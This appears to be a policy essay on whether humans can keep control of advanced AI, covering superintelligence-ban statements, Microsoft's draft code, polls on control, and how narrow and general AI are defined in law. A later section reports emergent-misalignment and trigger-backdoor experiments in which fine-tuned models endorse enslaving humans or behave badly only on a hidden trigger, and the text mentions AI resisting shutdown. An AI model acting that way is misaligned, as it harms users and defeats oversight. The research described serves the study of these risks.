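The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, states the proposal in one sentence, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories.

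The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. In late July 2026, the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main website appears to give a total of 134,015. The two counts may come from different dates or include different petitions, so the lower one is safer to use.

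The Statement mentions tools only in its introduction, which says they may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" and contrasts them with superintelligence that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The distinction depends only on capability. The Statement would prohibit a superintelligence that only answered questions, although Karnofsky would have called it a tool. It would allow an autonomous agent that worked at expert level in most fields, as long as the agent didn't far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre, who leads the institute behind the Statement, has a scheme of his own that is stricter about autonomous systems.

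A coalition that included trade unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The Declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

The Declaration's preamble describes a choice between two paths. On one, companies race to replace people, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. On the other, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" extend what people can do. The Declaration repeats the Statement's demand for a prohibition, with nearly the same two conditions, and adds rules about autonomy and design. Under these rules, powerful systems must have an off switch, and developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves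 autonomously or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems need an independent review before development if it isn't obvious that people can control them.

These rules would cover some coding agents that the Statement does not. An agent that can improve its own model without human involvement would break them even if it were far from superintelligent.

The Declaration is less clear about how much control people may give away. One principle is that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and another is that AI development must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future. A company that lets AI run one department can reverse that decision later. But if thousands of companies do the same and forget how to do the work themselves, their free choices could leave everyone with fewer options.

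### Microsoft's alternative

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, signed the Declaration. He also leads a team whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence.

When Suleyman (2025) announced Microsoft's superintelligence team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he described very advanced AI that always serves people, focuses on particular problems and has real limits on its autonomy. Fortune (2025) interpreted the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of Microsoft's rivals. Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*.

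Suleyman's main example is medicine. *The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases for readers to diagnose. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of them, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years and argues that separate systems for each field would be easier to contain than one system for everything.

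A machine that surpasses every doctor at diagnosis but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence in the usual sense. Aguirre would call it narrow, and the Statement wouldn't prohibit it. To that extent, Suleyman is recommending tool AI under another name. But he also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, which is a broad task. TechRadar also reported that the seven new models Microsoft presented under the humanist label included a coding model and the company's first reasoning model.

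Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, relies less on keeping systems narrow. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft aims for meaningful human control over the development of superintelligence. Suleyman described it in an interview with Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

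*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises Microsoft's draft rules, which rank predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence. Microsoft's models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and no customer can override these limits. The models must not resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down completely. They must keep their reasoning visible and stay within the task that the operator set. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must work under limits at least as strict and must also obey instructions to stop.

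Microsoft evidently expects its models to act as agents and even to manage other agents, since it wouldn't need a rule about delegation if they only answered questions. That is more autonomy than Karnofsky's idea of a tool would allow. Aguirre and Microsoft agree about off switches and about people having the last word, but they disagree about whether good rules are enough. Aguirre wants nobody to build a system that combines all three properties, while Microsoft would let its models become more capable as long as they follow the rules.

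Much therefore depends on whether training can make a model follow the code. A written rule against resisting shutdown describes what Microsoft wants, but it is not a guarantee in Aguirre's sense, which would need an estimate of the probability that the model will break the rule and a good reason to believe that estimate. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman acknowledged that the field was far from such a guarantee, writing that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than them.

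### Who would do the choosing

The proposals differ most in who they expect to make the choice. Karnofsky addressed researchers and treated the choice as a design decision for whoever builds a powerful system. That would work if only one careful team could build such a system. Drexler expected engineers and customers to prefer bounded services for practical reasons. Nobody would have to enforce anything if he was right about their preferences, but if he was wrong, his model includes no one who could stop the market from moving towards agents.

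Aguirre wants humanity to choose through its governments, starting with national rules such as compute caps and strict liability, and moving on to international agreements. He accepts that people might one day decide to build more powerful and independent systems, but thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision.

The Statement doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition. Its conditions give both scientists and the public a way to keep the prohibition in place, but someone would still have to judge when a consensus was broad enough. The Declaration goes further, requiring democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming society and rejecting "unilateral corporate or government decree". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, added a statement asking that workers have a say in when and how companies develop AI. Aguirre, whom Hardin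 quotes, describes the movement behind the Declaration as one of ordinary Americans, who can vote for American laws but have no vote on what a Chinese laboratory builds.

Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft code, but the company will decide what the final version says, and the code applies only to its own models. Suleyman acknowledges a "collective action problem", in which developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster, and says that solving it will take coordination among companies and governments.

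To control the direction of AI development in this way, people would have to bind every developer capable of building a superintelligence. Aguirre comes closest to saying how, but he does not think they are doing it now. He describes the current course as an "unchecked race" driven by the incentives of a few huge companies, and names political and social will as the key missing ingredient.

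## What experts and the public believe about control

Polls are the usual evidence of political will to limit AI, but they often fail to distinguish three beliefs: that people can control AI systems, that society can decide which systems companies build, and that society should decide. For example, someone may want a ban on superintelligence, doubt that any government could enforce it, and still trust engineers to build a working off switch.

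### Two clusters of expert belief

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

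Field then calculated the correlations between the ratings. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise and fall perfectly together, and 0 means there is no such pattern. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

The view of AI as a "controllable tool" consisted of the statements that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent" consisted of the statements that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

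These are clusters of statements, and many respondents didn't fit neatly into either. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements, which come from different clusters.

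Only 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn AIs off. Academics rated this statement 2.93 on average and people in industry 2.71, while safety researchers rated it 1.29, close to the lowest possible score. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, so their average comes from ten people at most.

Familiarity with safety research varied along the same lines. Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew this idea, 29% expected future AIs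 to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Most respondents (63%) had never come across the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's experiment gives the suggestion little support. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents' opinions hardly changed whichever text they read, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

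Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10% of those emailed replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded the study. People on such a fellowship would naturally know the vocabulary and take the risks seriously, which strengthens the link between that knowledge and concern in a small sample.

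All five statements in the clusters concern what AI systems will be like and how dangerous they are, not whether anyone can decide which systems get built. Field also asked when people should build AGI, and the answers correlated with beliefs about the off switch. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Confidence in the off switch may make people keener to build AGI, or wanting to build it may lead them to find reasons to trust the off switch.

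Larger expert surveys have similar problems. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to complete a survey published in 2024, and 2,778 took part. Half of them put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared catastrophe, and some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperformed people at every task. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign on extinction risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most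 researchers see such a risk, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it.

Dietterich's more basic objection was that few respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer. The objection also applies to Field's survey, and to optimistic answers as much as pessimistic ones.

### The Future of Life Institute's polls

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of the public with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call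 for superintelligence ban*, that total combines the 30% who chose "never" with the 34% who chose development only after safety and control are confirmed.

The wording probably raised support for the cautious options. Few people would say they want a machine before anyone knows whether it is safe, and the main alternatives were to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI, reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The description mentioned planning that could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and a possible jump from expert-level to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. But it also listed great scientific discoveries and said supporters expected enormous benefits, and 67% of respondents thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason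 to go ahead.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, stretched the result further. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who had no clear opinion and about 11% who were content to let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal course of business.

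In the poll, 64% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, but less publicized results show that 67% expected someone to build it and only 23% expected something to prevent it. For expert-level AI, 75% expected someone to build it and 15% expected something to prevent it. Many Americans evidently believe that society should decide what companies build, but doubt that it will.

Bryson Gillette calls this "perceived inevitability", which goes too far, because someone can expect a government to do nothing while believing that it could act. The 23% are also hard to interpret, because they include people who thought technical obstacles, rather than anyone's decision, would prevent superhuman AI.

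People who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do were more likely than others to oppose superhuman AI under current conditions (72% did) and to expect it (77% did). But the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" was scored as correct, so respondents who believed these things would score higher and also have more reason to worry.

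In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). In the broadest pair, 80% preferred a vision in which AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protection, no small group gains too much power, and companies answer for the harm they cause. Another 10% preferred a vision in which progress is fast, there are no heavy rules, and markets decide what works.

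Because each vision combined several issues, the 80% can't measure support for human control. A parent who wanted both fast progress and strict protection for children, for example, had to give up one of them. A narrower pair of options is more informative. Given that choice, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop it, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. These answers still only show what people want, so a respondent who thought control was already slipping away would choose the same option as one who thought it was secure.

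### How the alternative changes the answer

In 2023 the non-profit Sentience Institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, including about a ban on AI smarter than humans. The institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. The survey predates the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, which that institute believed was the first large public survey about AGI and superintelligence.

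In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join. The survey, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), set the same proposed ban against two different alternatives. The ban would temporarily cover systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
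|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | A ban on AGI smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
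| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% chose the ban, 66% standards |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose safety standards instead. The standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter could reasonably have thought they would achieve the ban's purpose with fewer drawbacks. A large majority may therefore agree with a prohibition in an agree-or-disagree question because most people dislike having no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting a September 2026 poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

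Supporters of stopping short of superintelligence need the public to prefer a ban even when politicians offer something milder, and the June poll suggests that it doesn't yet. The comparison is imperfect, because a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would begin well before superintelligence.

### What people feel they control

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, chapter "AI in Americans' lives"). About six in ten wanted more control, up six points in a year. An earlier Pew report, *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, found that AI experts largely wanted more control too. Pew has no campaign to promote and recruits its panel by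 sampling home addresses at random.

The question is about having a say in whether AI is used, which is easy to confuse with other kinds of control. A loan applicant may have no say in whether a bank uses AI to assess the application, even though the bank fully controls the software. The 57% figure is therefore not evidence that AI systems are escaping anyone's control. It does show that most Americans would find it odd to hear that "people" control AI, if "people" is supposed to include them.

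*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, came closer to asking whether society can steer AI. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet many people who doubt the government still want it to act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

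An autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also found that people wanted action. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. In Pew's survey, 63% said too fast, 19% said about right and 16% were unsure. The agreement on "too fast" makes that result more credible, since the two organisations used different questions and asked them months apart.

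Many people fear losing control of AI, but it isn't their main worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes polling in which voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption. In Sweden, about a third of respondents to the survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines, though many thought they were more than 20 years away.

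It is also unclear what respondents have in mind. When Pew asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Someone who thinks of ChatGPT and someone who thinks of the Terminator can both want AI "under human control" but mean quite different things by it.

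### From belief to control

A well-made poll can measure how many people hold a belief, how that number changes over time and which beliefs go together. But whether an off switch works is an engineering question, and the answer would be the same if Field's 35% had been 90%. Expert opinion is useful evidence when the experts have tested the thing in question, but nobody has tested an off switch on a superintelligence.

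Expert opinion also goes out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security professionals about AI, including the risk of losing control of it, and published the results around the start of September 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes the report's lead author as saying that many respondents had revised their predictions in the previous few months, and that recent incidents involving loss of control had all happened after the survey closed. Field's respondents answered even earlier, and only 27% of them thought existing methods could produce AGI.

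What people believe about their control over AI development can affect whether they have it. Politicians are more likely to pass limits on AI if voters want them, and voters are less likely to press for limits if they think superintelligence will come anyway. Polls are therefore evidence about public support, which collective control would need. They can't establish that a government could bind every developer, and American polls don't measure what the public wants in China.

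Voters can agree that AI calls for caution and still disagree about who should oversee it. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025, in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate AI.

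## Whether a line can be drawn between narrow and general AI

Whoever oversees AI will have to decide which systems a limit covers. Both arguments about control also depend on classifying systems. The tool argument starts from the claim that every AI system in use is narrow, and the proposal to stop short of superintelligence assumes that developers can tell when they are about to build it.

### A grid of performance and generality

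The best-known attempt to sort AI systems, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), classifies them by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Above the lowest AI level, it measures performance against people who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults literate and fluent in English.

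| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
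| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

AlphaFold is easy to classify as superhuman narrow AI because it outperforms the world's top scientists at its one task. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code competently. But a general system's level depends on how well it does at most tasks, and at most tasks ChatGPT was only "emerging". Morris and colleagues therefore called it "Emerging AGI", a label that doesn't imply general expertise.

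In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed mathematics as a weakness of general-purpose models, which have since proved major theorems. Current models would surely rank higher, but it is hard to say how much higher, because they left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, finds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI robustly with people.

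The grid also divides performance much more finely than generality. A narrow system has a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and a general one has a wide range, including learning new skills, but there is no rule for how wide a set of tasks must be to count as general. Morris and colleagues put language models in both columns, as general systems overall and as competent narrow AI for tasks such as writing short essays. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts the criticism that Morris and colleagues made generality an either-or property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose several levels of generality for AI agents. This is more realistic, but a law would still have to specify the level at which its duties begin.

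Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. In their view, greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose among them. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, uses their framework and argues that even a highly automated system can leave people with a high level of control. That may be true of a well-designed system, but a system's position on the grid doesn't show whether it is well designed.

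*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, praises the grid's levels for being explicit about autonomy but points out that the choice of tests and any future revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. That laboratory also makes some of the systems to be classified.

### Narrowness as dependence on human help

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines a system as narrow if people have to change it whenever a new situation calls for new behaviour. For example, a company might move its chatbot from answering customers to checking contracts. If someone has to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, connect it to new documents or retrain it, the chatbot is narrow, however many subjects it can discuss. Kriuk concludes that large language models are mostly narrow, because writing prompts is as much a human adjustment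 as retraining is.

Kriuk treats narrowness as a matter of degree and offers a rough measure of how far a system has left it behind. Let *h* be the average number of settings that people must choose before the system can do a new task, and *h*max the number for a specialised system that experts tune by hand. Let ρ be the system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. Then:

adaptivity = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × ρ

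A system that needs 90% fewer settings than the specialised one (5 instead of 50) and performs 90% as well scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kriuk admits that the measure is crude and that developers could game it by moving human choices into the system's fixed design.

The definition also has odd results. One of Kriuk's examples of an adaptive system is a program that solves a certain kind of equation and chooses its own method and step size. Although the program can do nothing else, it is less narrow than ChatGPT within its field under this definition.

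The ChatGPT of 2023 was general according to Morris and colleagues and narrow according to Kriuk. Both classifications are reasonable, since Morris and colleagues looked at what the system could do and Kriuk at how much help it needed. But only Kriuk's is consistent with the tool argument's claim that every AI system in use is narrow. The argument also claims that people can correct or stop any narrow system.

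The argument works only if "narrow" has a different meaning in each of its two claims. In Kriuk's sense, the first claim is roughly true of ordinary chatbots, but the second doesn't follow, because a system can need people to keep adjusting it without those people being able to stop it in time. When attackers design inputs to make a narrow system fail, for example, Kriuk notes that people have to analyse the attack and respond, and by then the damage may be done. In Morris and colleagues' sense, the second claim is more plausible, because a system with one clearly scoped task has fewer ways to surprise anyone, but the first has been false since ChatGPT at the latest.

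An AI system can be general and still be under human control. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from general systems below expert level to come mostly from what people do with them. They associate the danger of an AI deceiving its operators mainly with the top two levels of their scale.

Agents complicate Kriuk's verdict further. A coding agent that finds its own way around an obstacle has done some of the adapting itself, so it is less narrow than a chatbot that runs on the same model.

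### One training task, many abilities

A regulator might try to avoid these difficulties by judging a system by what its developers trained it to do. A language model looks narrow by that test, since most of its training consists of predicting the next word in a text.

Aguirre calls this misleading, because predicting text well takes many abilities. Text includes translations, legal opinions, computer programs and worked sums, and a model that can add will be better at predicting the answer to a sum. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers to many kinds of request, which makes it more general. Aguirre notes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, developed many abilities that its trainers did not predict or intend.

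A program that trains only on chess games also has one training task, but it can learn only about chess from them. Whether a system is narrow or general depends on how much of the world it must learn about to do its training task well, and people can't judge that from the task's name.

### Why the three properties rise together

Aguirre's scheme treats AI as more manageable when it lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence, but he concedes that raising one of the three tends to raise the others. For example, people can leave a more accurate model to work alone for longer because it is more reliable. Morris and colleagues also link generality to autonomy. They think an AI may need broad skills to work well as a collaborator or agent, including knowing when to ask for help and understanding what people know and want.

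The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 are a good example. Developers trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Aguirre reports that on a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. Human experts averaged about 70%. These were gains in intelligence, but they also made the models a better basis for agents, because a model that can plan and check the many steps of a physics problem can use much of the same skill on a software project.

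An AI system can become more capable without becoming more general. AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish, for example, are superhuman at their tasks but have gained no generality from it. Capability and generality are much more closely linked in systems built on general-purpose models, which are also the hardest to classify as narrow or general.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make specialised products by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one task. This may also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

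In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in experiments they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

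The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The original model gave harmful answers 0% of the time, while the fine-tuned model unexpectedly gave them 20% of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". The 20% applies to questions the researchers had selected, so it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

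Their control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples seem to show, as if it had learned to be an assistant that secretly harms its users.

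The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. It also appeared after training only on number sequences, which came from a model instructed to be evil and often included numbers such as 666. In another experiment, the researchers produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A company that tested such a model without the trigger could easily miss the problem.

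By November 2026, researchers could partly predict how far bad behaviour would spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five smaller models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about other subjects. Let *p*in be the share of unsafe answers in the training subject and *p*out the share in another subject. They found that, approximately:

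Φ⁻¹(*p*out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. The slope β measures how much of a change in the training subject carries over to the other subject. A single line fitted all five models closely for most pairs of subjects, including medicine and do-it-yourself advice. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate.

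Adjusting the usual training settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, hardly changed the slope. It reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues had more success training only the last three of a model's layers, the successive stages that process text. For medicine and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. So developers may be able to limit how far some trained behaviours spread. But the method failed for excessive flattery, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

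Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), however, report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, and that the training schedules they tried didn't keep it narrow. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that behaviour spreads less when a model learns it in a context far from the model's usual character.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They reproduced the effect in one model with risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misalignment and even protect the model against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They concluded that both the misalignment and its apparent cure are brittle. This brittleness is a good reason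 to distrust precise rates, and it offers little reassurance to a company that wants its product to behave predictably.

These experiments undermine the idea that giving a general-purpose model a narrow job makes it a narrow tool. They do not show that a truly narrow system would go wrong in the same way. The models could already discuss almost anything before the extra training, whereas AlphaFold cannot express views on world government or any other subject.

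### Narrow but dangerous

Even a system that everyone agrees is narrow may not be safe. Aguirre's example is an AI with expert ability in virology. It could be useless at everything else and take no action of its own, but still help someone make a virus more infectious. Its user might have complete control over it, and the danger would come from that control. Morris and colleagues worry similarly about general systems that learn chemical engineering before they learn sound ethical reasoning.

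A law that restricted only general AI would not cover the virology system. The law would need separate rules for dangerous knowledge, however it defined generality.

### How the law copes with a blurred line

Supporters of limits can reply that laws often draw sharp lines across gradual differences. People don't all become safe drivers at the same age, but a minimum driving age still works because it is easy to check and roughly right. This reply supports the proposal to stop short of superintelligence, which needs a workable rule, but not the tool argument, because a legal definition can't make existing systems easier to correct or stop.

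The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the leading example. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition is about as vague as the general column in the DeepMind grid. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that meets both conditions and can only do a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count.

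The Act uses a higher compute threshold to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its autonomy and the tools it can use, and it can change the threshold as technology advances. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers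 from August 2026, and developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Training compute is easier to measure than generality, but it is an imperfect substitute. Aguirre notes that better data and algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and that reasoning models gain ability by computing more after training, when they answer questions. A developer could therefore build a more capable model than GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A specialised virology model might need far less.

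The EU can tolerate classification errors because a model that crosses its line faces extra duties, not a ban. If the EU classifies a harmless model as risky, the developer does some unnecessary testing. Mistakes in either direction would be more serious under a prohibition on superintelligence, since a line drawn too low would outlaw useful tools and one drawn too high might allow a system that nobody could stop. Lawmakers could leave a wide safety margin, as Aguirre's compute caps are meant to do, but this would also ban some safe tools.

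## Why developers move from narrow tools to general agents

Even a clear legal limit would be hard to maintain if developers had strong reasons to break it. Two pressures could reverse a decision to favour narrow tools. One is towards autonomy, because waiting for people slows a system down. The other is towards generality, because one system that does many jobs may be cheaper and more useful than a separate tool for each.

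### The economic case for agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in the market. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech meaning that users and competition favour agents. Gwern was answering proposals like Karnofsky's, in which AI only gives information and people approve and carry out every action.

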